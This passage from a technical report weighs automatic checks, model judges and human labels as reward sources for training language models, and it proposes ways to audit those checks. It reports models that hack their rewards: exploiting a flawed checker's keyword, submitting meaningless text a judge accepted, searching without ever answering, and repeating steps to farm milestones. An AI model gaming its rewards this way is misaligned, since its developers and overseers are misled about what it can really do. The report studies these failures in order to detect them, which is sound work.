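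The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the pull requests that passed. Some of these didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others were correct but badly written.

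The developer's goal determines how many of these count as false passes. About half of the passes were false if the goal is code that maintainers would merge, but a badly written fix is still correct if the goal is only to fix the reported problem. Developers should choose the goal before marking starts, or two experts will apply different standards.

METR had maintainers review 31 pull requests that the tests had rejected, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid fix for only one issue. This is consistent with OpenAI's audit, which looked for tasks where a strong model kept failing. A sample of 27 issues is also too small to rule out that the tests reject valid fixes for nearly one in five.

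The models had a single attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, which made the test harder. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later ones may do better.

### The dispute over wrong rewards

Several papers from 2025 suggested that training could tolerate a surprising number of wrong rewards, and Gupta and Joshi describe two of them. Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct.

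Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that this tolerance is largely an illusion. Shao and colleagues had also trained a model on reference answers that were all supposed to be wrong, and came within 5% of the result with correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. They had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong answers with those lists, and used GPT-5 to catch differences in format. After checking samples by hand, they removed 16.4% of the data.

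They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set of wrong answers, and also tested other kinds of error:

| Rewards used in training | Model | Result compared with correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards (Shao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7.7 points lower on MATH-500 |
| Reversed for 40% of questions (Lv and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.8 points lower on MATH-500 |
| Half of the reference answers wrong (Zhu and Kang) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Over 3 points lower on MATH-500 |
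| All of the reference answers wrong (Zhu and Kang) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 |
| Human errors in database queries (Zhu and Kang) | Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters | 5.7 to 12.1 points lower |

The papers' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Part of their disagreement is over which baseline to use. A model trained with bad rewards can score well above its starting point and still several points below what it would have scored with correct rewards. The comparison with correct rewards is the useful one for a developer deciding whether to pay for better data.

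The kind of error also matters. If 40% of rewards are reversed at random, right attempts still receive 0.2 more reward on average than wrong ones. In Zhu and Kang's data, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model being trained, had written the wrong answers itself. On those questions, the check always rejected the right answer and rewarded a mistake the model was already likely to make. The model received 149% more reward from these answers than from correct ones because it could repeat its own errors. When allowed several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than it had before training. Zhu and Kang also point out that a rule-based checker always marks the same answer the same way, so its errors are more like wrong answer keys than random reversals.

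Random rewards have a gap of 0 and carry no information about which answers are right, so that improvement must have another source. The model may have already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent competition, and Llama models improved little or got worse. Other researchers think the training algorithm strengthened habits the model already had. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

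A developer can guard against this by adding two cheap comparison runs, one with random rewards and one that rewards only the answer's format. The developer should test the models from all the runs on problems published after the original model's training data ends. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, training on wrong answers did no better than rewarding the format alone.

Random errors can also do harm. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual attempts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30%. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the more reassuring results may not apply to other models.

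Correcting the data seems safer than relying on an algorithm to compensate for its errors. Zhu and Kang tried five improved training methods with half of the answers wrong, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct answers. One of these methods was designed to correct for wrong rewards and was given the true error rate. For the database task, people corrected 372 of 600 examples, and all five models improved by more than 5 points.

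### Errors that grow during training

Random errors in the check occur equally often however the model writes its attempts, but systematic errors depend on some feature of the attempt, such as its format or a particular phrase. Reward hacking develops when the model learns to produce that feature. An error that affected one attempt in a thousand at the start may then affect most of them later.

Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled test by Egashira and colleagues, who deliberately added flaws to a check for arithmetic tasks. With an accurate check, the trained model solved 85.6% of the tasks. When the check also rewarded wrong answers that contained a certain word, the model solved only 0.6%. With a flaw tied to a different word, the model's score stopped improving at 64.3%. When a flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

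The damage depended on how often the feature appeared at the start and how much extra reward it brought. If the model solves a task 90% of the time, a guaranteed pass earns on average only 0.1 more reward than an honest attempt. If it solves the task 2% of the time, the difference is 0.98. Cheating therefore adds the most reward on hard tasks, where false passes also make up the largest share of rewards.

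Checks can have such flaws without anyone adding them. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based checker backed up by a small model judge. They then fine-tuned the judge to make it more accurate and repeated the training with it. Among answers the rule-based checker had rejected, the fine-tuned judge recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it passed were correct, up from 68%.

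| Check used in training | Best average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Rule-based checker alone | 55.0 |
| With the original judge | 57.3 |
| With the more accurate judge | 55.6 |

At regular intervals during training, GPT-4o rescored the model's attempts at 1,000 training questions. With the more accurate judge, the training reward jumped after about 450 steps, but GPT-4o's score didn't jump with it and later fell steeply. The model had learned to submit trivial or meaningless text that the judge accepted. With another judge, which gives its verdict without writing out reasoning, the training reward and GPT-4o's score stayed within 0.004 of each other throughout.

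A test on a fixed set of answers would have favoured the judge that failed. The original judge showed similar weaknesses when it was given meaningless answers directly. The team suspects that Qwen2.5-7B was too weak to find these weaknesses, so a stronger model might exploit a check that had worked well before.

The effects can spread beyond the original task. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which six models learned from examples written by another model. Of these examples, 1.2% contained reward hacking. Two of the six models began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Cai and colleagues found that training a Llama model with uncorrected reward errors lowered its score on a separate science test from 73.9 to 43.9.

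### A checking procedure

A developer needs to test the check with real attempts, both before and during training, because reviewing the tasks on paper isn't enough. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, it had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks. At least 82 flawed tasks still got through, and engineers found them only when they examined tasks that a model kept failing.

1. Have experts solve about 50 randomly chosen tasks without seeing the reference solution or the tests, then submit their work to the check. When it rejects a solution, a second expert decides whether the solver or the check was wrong. This can reveal requirements that the task's author forgot to mention.
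2. Have the model make 64 attempts at every task. Review a sample of the tasks that never pass and leave out the rest for now. Run the check twice on some of the same attempts to see whether the verdict changes. Also submit blank, meaningless and deliberately wrong answers, none of which should pass.
3. Mark 200 passes and 200 fails by hand and calculate the two error rates. If the model rarely succeeds, the wrong share of passes matters more than the reward gap.
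4. At ten points during training, read 50 attempts with high rewards, especially on tasks where the pass rate has suddenly risen. The reader should look at how each attempt earned its reward, because some may have found the solution instead of working it out.
5. Keep a second check that training never uses, such as a separate set of tests or a different kind of judge. Score about 1,000 attempts with it at each of the same ten points. If the reward rises but the second score doesn't, stop the run and go back to the last version where they agreed.

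The second check should stay out of the reward, or the model may learn to exploit that check's weaknesses too. Occasionally using a trusted check as the reward doesn't reliably fix the problem. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, switching to a perfect check every 10 steps helped when a flaw had only stalled progress, but preventing a collapse required switching every 2 steps.

The table estimates the human work for a set of programming tasks. All the times are assumptions, and a short pilot should replace them.

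| Work | Amount | Time for each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind solves | 50 tasks | 2 hours | 100 |
| Reviewing tasks that never pass | 50 tasks | 1 hour | 50 |
| Marking passes and fails | 400 attempts, two people each | 10 minutes per person | 133 |
| Reading high-scoring attempts | 500 attempts | 10 minutes | 83 |
| Writing tests for the second check | 100 tasks | 1 hour | 100 |
| Total | | | 466 |

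At the earlier estimate of $152 an hour for expert time, this comes to about $71,000. That would add less than 4% to the price of 1,000 tasks bought at $2,000 each, but it would far exceed the cost of 1,000 automatically generated tasks at a few cents each.

The human work doesn't have to grow with the number of tasks, though. If one automatic process produced 50,000 tasks, the developer could use the same samples to estimate its error rates for about $1.40 per task. The samples wouldn't identify every faulty task, but when tasks are cheap, the developer can discard any that look doubtful.

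## Experiments that train the same task on different feedback

A check with low error rates can still train a worse model than human labels would, and a much cheaper check might do just as well. Researchers can test for this by training on the same task twice and changing only the feedback. Few studies have done this cleanly, and most of them cover school mathematics, summaries or chat.

### Final answers against human step labels

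In an early comparison at DeepMind, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Some models learned only from whether the final answer was right. Reinforcement learning for these models consisted of repeatedly keeping the attempts with the right answer and training the model to reproduce them. Other models learned from people, who wrote full solutions for the model to imitate or marked the first major mistake in a model's solution.

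The team measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model got wrong, and trace error, the share of right answers that the model reached through at least one wrong step. People estimated trace error by reading 200 right answers from each model. Each model made 96 attempts per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose the answer.

| Training | How the answer was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
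|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating written solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating written solutions | Reward model trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

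A model trained by checking its final answers got nearly as many problems right as one trained to imitate full solutions, even though a final answer is 1 to 4 tokens long and a full solution is hundreds. But more of its right answers came from bad reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the correct total of 12 masks in two days.

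Bad reasoning also made it harder to tell which answers to trust. When the models could decline the 30% of problems on which the reward model was least confident, final-answer error fell about fivefold for models trained by imitation but only threefold for those trained on final answers.

The two reward models performed almost equally well. The one trained on final answers agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. Reinforcement learning with this reward model instead of the final-answer check cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

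The last row of the table shows what a few human step labels add to many automatic labels, not what human step labels would achieve alone. The team had only 9,856 human step labels, on 1,560 solutions, so it started the step-level reward model from the weights of the one trained on final answers. That earlier model was trained on 96 attempts per problem, which comes to about 683,000 attempts if the team used all 7,118 training problems. The result is also uncertain, because the 3.5% trace error could be anywhere from 0.5% to 6.5%, depending on whether a mistake counts only when both raters see it or when either does.

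Final-answer checks also suit mathematics because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues point out that in other tasks a model can raise its score by behaving badly, for example by manipulating users into reporting that they are satisfied.

Lightman and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, then collected many more human step labels, this time for MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and named the dataset PRM800K. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) summarises both studies as finding that reward models trained on step labels were more reliable than those trained on final answers. The labels were very expensive, so later researchers looked for ways to label steps without people.

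### Step labels from estimation, a model judge and people

The usual way to label steps automatically is Monte Carlo estimation. A program divides a solution into steps, and a model completes the solution several times from the end of each step. If any completion reaches the right answer, the step counts as correct. Nobody has to read the solution, but the model has to generate many completions. With eight per step, a ten-step solution needs 80.

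Monte Carlo estimation measures whether the model can still reach the right answer, which is a different thing from whether the step is correct. Suppose a correct step leads into a difficult part of the problem, and only 10% of completions succeed. All eight will fail about 43% of the time, and the correct step will be labelled wrong. Now suppose a step contains a mistake, but the model repairs or cancels it in 10% of completions. At least one of the eight will succeed 57% of the time, and the mistake will pass. (Both percentages are arithmetic on invented success rates.)

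In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) compared this method with labelling by a model judge and by people. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by estimation and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. For human labels, they used about 264,000 solutions from PRM800K. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each set, then had each model choose the best of eight attempts at problems from seven benchmarks. They also tested the models on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions.

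| Source of step labels | Solutions | Right answers, best of eight | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three reward models rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Their differences on the first test are small, and none of them beat a majority vote among the eight attempts, which got 66.2%. On ProcessBench, the model trained on human labels did clearly best, with less than a third of the data.

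Solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps help explain the reversal. Two mistakes may cancel out, or a model may give the right answer even though its steps don't lead to it. People who read right-answer solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct found flawed steps in a substantial share of them, and more often on harder problems. The best-of-eight test counts only final answers, so a reward model can score lower for correctly rejecting such a solution. ProcessBench includes 259 flawed solutions with right answers to problems from Omni-MATH, its hardest set. The reward model trained on human labels located the error in 28.2% of them, while one trained on Math-Shepherd, an older set of estimated labels, located it in 1.2%.

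The best source of labels also depended on the difficulty of the problems. On GSM8K, the reward model trained on estimated labels scored 74.0 and the one trained on human labels scored 68.2. On the harder Omni-MATH, they scored 19.8 and 44.3. The model trained on estimated labels accepted only 54.4% of sound Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 95.4% for the one trained on the judge's labels. One would expect this if completions on hard problems often failed even when they started from correct steps. The effect of difficulty may also explain why Uesato and colleagues got such good step judgements from final answers alone, since they tested only on GSM8K.

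Estimation and the model judge labelled the same solutions, but the human labels in PRM800K cover different ones, all to problems from MATH. This difference in material may explain part of the human labels' lead. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 61.2 on ProcessBench when used directly, about 15 points higher than the reward model trained with its labels. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9, more than any reward model in the study. A developer with few attempts to score could therefore do better by using a judge on each one than by training a small reward model on the judge's labels.

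Zhang and colleagues also combined the two automatic methods by keeping only solutions where both placed the error at the same step. A reward model trained on the remaining data, about 40% of the total, did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter reward model used the same filter and scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% on best of eight, beating the model trained on human labels in both tests. They didn't expand or filter the human labels in a similar way, so these results don't establish that the automatic labels were better.

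None of these tests used the reward models to train the model that writes the solutions. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step scores can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, so a high ProcessBench score does not guarantee a safe reward. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* cites 2026 research that trains step-level checkers with formal verification tools instead of human labels. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies step labels to questions that a model answers by searching documents, where each step must be logical and supported by the passages found. It notes that most research on step-level rewards still concerns formal reasoning.

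### BLEU against a reward model

Open-ended requests have no final answer to check. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used BLEU as the reward instead, comparing each attempt with a reference answer. From a pool of 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, they chose the 5,000 on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They then trained three models with GRPO, once with BLEU as the reward and once with a strong reward model that has 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1-mini judged the results on four benchmarks, with these average scores:

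| Training on the 5,000 prompts | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

(The Llama model had already learned from the whole pool of 50,000 prompts, because it could barely follow instructions before.)

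Chang and colleagues call BLEU competitive with the reward model. This is fair for Qwen2.5-7B, which gained almost 90% as much with BLEU as with the reward model, and for Llama, which did slightly better with BLEU. Qwen2.5-3B gained only about 60% as much. The random reward did little for one model and harmed the other, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7B models without knowing which model had written each answer. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer better or equal in 67.5% of pairs. The other did so in 52.5% and preferred the reward-model answer in the remaining 47.5%. Results on an automatic measure of factual accuracy were more favourable to BLEU, which did better than the reward model on two sets of questions and about the same on a third.

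These results seem to contradict the early experiments with ROUGE. Training with ROUGE as the only reward made summaries harder to read, and ROUGE was about as accurate as a coin toss at choosing between better summaries. In *BLEUBERI*, BLEU with five references picked the answer that users preferred 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.1% for always picking the longer answer.

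Part of the difference probably comes from which answers were compared. Chang and colleagues took their pairs from Chatbot Arena, where two different models answer the same request and one answer is often plainly better. Their references were also strong. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU agreed with users over 72% of the time. With references from a model of half a billion parameters, agreement fell to 60.9%, worse than choosing by length. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to better references, stronger starting models and better training algorithms.

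In a larger sample of prompts, BLEU's choices were a poor match for those of reward models on mathematics and reasoning, probably because people can write the same expression in many ways.

Chang and colleagues' results also differ from those of more recent experiments by Jiang and colleagues, in which training with BLEU did worse than fine-tuning on the same references for all three models. In Chang and colleagues' study, BLEU did better than fine-tuning by 4.6 and 1.6 points on the Qwen models and worse by 1.0 on Llama. Selecting prompts with low BLEU scores may have helped, since they found that their method worked best on such prompts. The two teams also used different references and benchmarks, so it is not yet clear which difference mattered.

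Each prompt had eight attempts, so one run contained 40,000 scored attempts, less than 1% of the number in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run. A longer run would give a model more opportunity to exploit BLEU. For short runs, BLEU has the practical advantage of scoring attempts up to 48 times as fast as the reward model. It needs no comparisons, but a person or model still has to write good references.

### Human against model comparisons

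*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) tested whether a language model could replace the people who compare outputs. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The team used existing sets of comparisons for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts (about 92,000 pairs), giving helpful chat responses (over 40,000) and giving harmless ones (over 40,000). They trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on PaLM 2 Large's labels for the same pairs, then used each to train a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Three people then judged each set of outputs.

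| | Model labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the fine-tuned baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful responses preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Responses judged harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The difference between training on human labels and training on model labels was not statistically significant for summaries or helpfulness, but model labels did better on harmlessness. On all three tasks, the reward model trained on model labels was worse at predicting held-out human choices, for instance 74.2% against 79.3% on summaries. A developer who compared only the reward models would have wrongly expected human labels to train better summarisers.

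The larger judge agreed with people more often. On summaries, PaLM 2 Large agreed with them 78.0% of the time and the Extra-Small version 62.7%. In 56% of pairs, the Extra-Small version chose the same position even after the two summaries were swapped, so it was often judging by order. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by asking about every pair in both orders and averaging the answers. They compare the 78.0% with the lower 73 to 77% agreement between human raters, but they measured the 78.0% only on pairs where the original rater had been confident.

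Lee and colleagues estimated that a human label costs $0.67 and a model label $0.06:

human: 304 words × $0.11 per 50 words = $0.67

model: 2 × (830 input tokens × $0.03 + 61 output tokens × $0.06) ÷ 1,000 = $0.057, rounded to $0.06

The human price came from Google's labelling service in 2023. It is between the cost of one rater ($0.46) and three raters ($1.37) under this report's earlier assumptions. The model price was for GPT-4, but the labels in the experiment came from PaLM 2, so the price and the label quality are for different models. Neither price includes training the raters or setting up the model's labelling process.

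Lee and colleagues then trained a reward model for the summarising task on human-labelled and model-labelled comparisons together. People preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 71% of the time, against 74% for human labels alone. The difference wasn't significant, so adding model labels brought no measurable improvement. The team suggests training on model labels first and then collecting human comparisons of the improved model's outputs, or using far more model labels than human ones, but it tested neither idea. Liu and colleagues describe theoretical work from 2026 on recovering people's preferences from many biased model labels and a few good human ones.

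Model labels can fail when the judge can't tell whether an answer is correct. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that basic model labelling lowered people's overall satisfaction with a model's responses, and attributes this to the labeller's limited abilities. Its remedy is hybrid labelling, in which the labeller checks correctness as well as stating a preference. The study applied this only to mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where answers can be verified, and the trained model became both more helpful and more harmless than with basic labels. For code, it proposes that the labeller write unit tests first and then compare the explanations. These findings are compatible with the result for summaries, because a judge of summaries is given the whole Reddit post, while a judge of mathematics has to work out the answer.

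*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, extracts yes-or-no judgements from people's written comments on a response, such as "yes" for accurate information or "no" for readable code. Reward models trained on these judgements have explicit criteria, as an automatic check does, but can cover qualities that no program can test. People still have to write the comments, and Scheurer and colleagues found that this took three times as long as making a comparison.

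*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) tested a simpler use of labels, training classifiers to detect hate speech with a collection of 278,000 German political comments from TikTok. Classifiers trained on many model labels outperformed those trained on human labels, at about a tenth of the cost. This held for both GPT-5.2 and an open Qwen model, but only when the researchers split the task into the two questions the human annotators had answered. Only GPT-5.2 matched the human balance between false alarms and missed cases. Other versions flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition, an error that an overall accuracy figure could hide.

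A classifier learns to sort a fixed kind of text and doesn't learn to write new text that its labeller would rate highly. The study therefore supports using model labels to train a moderation filter, but it doesn't show how well they would work as a reward in reinforcement learning.

### Differences by task and unequal budgets

| Task | Result | What the experiment held equal |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | Final-answer checks match written solutions on answers but not on reasoning | Problems |
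| Finding errors in harder mathematics | Human labels beat a model judge, which beats estimation | Solutions, for the judge and estimation only |
| General requests, mostly writing | A reward model beats BLEU on two of three models | Prompts and number of attempts |
| Summaries and helpful chat | Model and human comparisons do equally well | Pairs of outputs |
| Harmless chat | Model comparisons do better | Pairs of outputs |
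| Detecting hate speech | Model labels do better when there are many of them | Labelling questions, in the successful version |

Cheap feedback worked best where the text contained everything the labeller needed, or where a wrong step usually led to a wrong answer. Human labels were most clearly better for finding errors in hard reasoning. That advantage may not last, because the judge in the Qwen experiment dates from 2024 and o1-mini was already far better than it at the same task. Repeating the experiment with a current judge would be more informative than relying on the old ranking.

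Most of these studies used the same prompts or pairs for each feedback source, but developers usually have a fixed budget. At Lee and colleagues' prices, labelling 92,000 pairs costs about $5,500 with a model and about $61,600 with people. For $5,500, a developer could buy about 8,200 human labels. The experiment used 92,000 labels from each source, so it doesn't show which source would give better results for $5,500.

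Having eleven times as many labels might help only a little. If the gain from a reward model grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as Aouad and colleagues propose, 92,000 labels would allow a gain only about 13% larger than 8,200 equally good ones would (our calculation). A bias in the model's labels could easily cancel that advantage. The model's clearer advantage is speed, since people would need about 1,500 hours to compare 92,000 pairs at a minute each. Lee and colleagues mention faster labelling as a benefit but don't measure it.

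## Dividing a budget between people, automatic checks and model judges

A developer with a fixed budget doesn't have to pick a single source of feedback. The sources can share the work, and their prices suggest an order:

1. Send every task that a program can check to an automatic check.
2. For the rest, write down what a good answer needs in a rubric for each prompt.
3. Have a model judge mark attempts against the rubric.
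4. Send people the cases that the judge probably got wrong.
5. Have people mark a random sample of the judge's work, and keep that sample out of training.

People appear late in this list because their time costs the most.

### Price, bias and delay of model judges

Model judges are the usual substitute when no program can score a task and there are too many attempts for people to mark. According to Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a label from a frontier model costs less than $0.01 in 2026, while a human label costs $1 or more. At those prices, $10,000 buys more than a million model labels or at most 10,000 human ones.

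A model can judge even long attempts cheaply. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on household tasks in a text game. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read about 7,000 tokens per attempt and marked which steps made progress. Judging the 128 attempts in a training step cost about $0.20, or 0.16 cents each.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. This understates human bias, since Wen and colleagues' raters shared a tendency to accept convincing wrong answers. But it explains why buying more model labels can't fix a biased judge. If a judge wrongly prefers its own style in 10% of pairs, it will do so in about 500,000 of 5 million, and the model trained on its labels will learn that style. Lambert cites research showing that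 judges prefer their own responses to those of other models. Using a judge from a different model family should reduce this problem, and showing the judge each pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, reduces the effect of position.

Model judges are noisy too. When Chen and colleagues had the same judge annotate 1,000 failed attempts twice, the two sets agreed well on which steps made progress (kappa of 0.84) but less well on errors (0.68) and repairs (0.59). Six reviewers examined 54 annotations, most chosen because they were difficult, and found 34 correct, 12 with minor errors and 8 with major ones.

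A model judge can also slow training. In one early run, each training step took 1,259 seconds while the judge's shared online service was congested. In a later pair of runs, a step took 512 seconds with an online judge and 506 with a small local one. Chen and colleagues warn that these timings come from shared machines and aren't a controlled benchmark. If congestion caused the whole difference between the early and later runs, it would add about 31 hours to a 150-step run.

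The early run also made only eight calls to the judge at a time. At the typical 16 seconds per call, 128 calls would take a calculated 256 seconds even without congestion, compared with 32 seconds if the code made 64 calls at a time. A developer should therefore check how many calls the training code makes at once before paying for a faster service.

The local judge was an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 23,500 of the larger judge's annotations. The model trained with it succeeded at 92.2% of tasks at its best, compared with 89.1% for the one trained with the larger judge, a difference within the noise. The local judge handled 61 to 109 long attempts a minute on one graphics processor, so it could judge a whole step in about two minutes or less. Lambert thinks most developers don't need to train their own judge unless the task involves a lot of private information. Avoiding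 a congested service is another good reason to train one.

### Writing a rubric once for each prompt

With a rubric, people write criteria once for each prompt instead of grading every output. A rubric also makes the model judge's task easier, because the judge answers several narrow questions instead of deciding which of two answers is better overall.

Lambert gives an example in which a museum curator wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Five of its ten criteria are hard rules, such as naming exactly five artefacts and taking each from a different culture and period. The other five are general principles, such as using engaging language.

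In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes the rubric from a question and a reference answer. It sorts the criteria into four categories: essential facts or safety checks, important points, optional extras and common pitfalls. In a version for science questions, the model is asked to write 7 to 20 criteria. The first three categories have weights from 1 to 5, and pitfalls have a weight of −1 or −2.

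A simple reward is the total weight of the criteria that an attempt meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. In an invented example, a user asks about sudden chest pain, and the rubric has five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains the likely causes | 4 | Yes | No |
| Lists other warning signs | 3 | Yes | No |
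| Uses plain language | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Is brief | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 9 ÷ 14 = 0.64 | 7 ÷ 14 = 0.50 |

Training would favour answer A, which leaves out the most important thing. To avoid this, the developer can give a reward of 0 to any attempt that misses an essential criterion.

In specialised subjects, experts may have to write the criteria, as physicians did for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. Suppose a doctor needs 30 minutes to write a rubric and 6 minutes to mark one answer. At the earlier estimate of $152 an hour, the rubric costs $76 and each mark $15.20. If a model judge then applies the rubric for one cent per answer, this becomes cheaper than having the doctor mark them after about five answers. For 1,000 prompts with 16 answers each, the rubrics and the judge would cost about $76,000, while having doctors mark every answer would cost about $243,000.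 The rubrics can also be reused in the next run.

Model-written rubrics are much cheaper than those written by people, but a model may overlook the same things when writing the criteria as when marking the answers. Lambert notes that even model-written rubrics become expensive when every prompt needs its own, so developers often start from a general rubric for each subject.

According to Lambert, training with rubrics has meaningfully improved skills such as scientific reasoning and factuality. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which using automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either reward alone. Another study used rubrics to penalise unsound steps in mathematics, which a check of the final answer can't detect. So it can be worth adding a rubric even where an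 automatic check exists.

### How models exploit the criteria

A model can learn to meet the criteria without doing the task. Chen and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. All versions of the training kept a reward for the whole attempt, based on whether the final answer was right. The versions differed in the rewards they gave for individual steps:

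| Reward for individual steps | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| For finding the facts the question needs | 36.9% at its best |
| For committing to an answer, with a penalty for not answering | 24.6% |
| Both | 41.6% |

When the step reward covered only the facts found, accuracy peaked early. From training step 330 on, the model ran three searches on every validation question, never answered, and scored 0%. It could keep most of the step reward without answering. The final-answer reward could no longer correct this, because it gives no signal when every attempt fails. With only the reward for committing to an answer, the model stopped searching.

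This kind of failure can also happen without a flawed judge. In an earlier experiment with the household game, the team took milestones directly from the game's state. One version rewarded progress but never penalised losing it, so a model could in principle earn the same reward repeatedly by undoing and repeating a step. During training, the number of rewarded events per attempt rose from 8.6 to 17.3, while the success rate fell from 17% to 14%.

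These rewards tracked an agent's steps, but a rubric for a written answer is more likely to be exploited through padding, as when Jiang and colleagues' model stuffed its answers with keywords. Before training, a developer can write a few useless answers that meet as many criteria as possible and see how the judge scores them. The developer can also test the judge on old failed attempts. With the first version of Chen and colleagues' instructions, the judge gave nearly full marks to 12% of 51 failed attempts. This fell to 2% after they told it to check that the agent had the right object and the right number of objects.

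### Choosing which labels to buy from people

The fourth step in the list requires finding the judge's mistakes without having people check everything. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find them:

1. GPT-4o labels all the comparisons, and a reward model learns from its labels.
2. The reward model scores both outputs in each pair. If it gives the output GPT-4o chose a much higher score, the label is probably right. If the scores are close, or GPT-4o's choice scores lower, the label is suspect.
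3. People label some of the suspect pairs. Where the reward model disagrees most strongly with GPT-4o, the program reverses the label without asking anyone.
4. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated several times, and the model labels that look reliable. The process then starts again from step 2.

The team ran this on a quarter of the data and used the final reward model to label the rest. They tested the method on Anthropic's chat comparisons, where people labelled 6% of the pairs, and on comparisons of Reddit summaries, where people labelled 7%. They then used DPO to train a model on each set of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained model's outputs to those of the model before DPO.

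| Source of labels | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with randomly chosen pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with selected pairs labelled by people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
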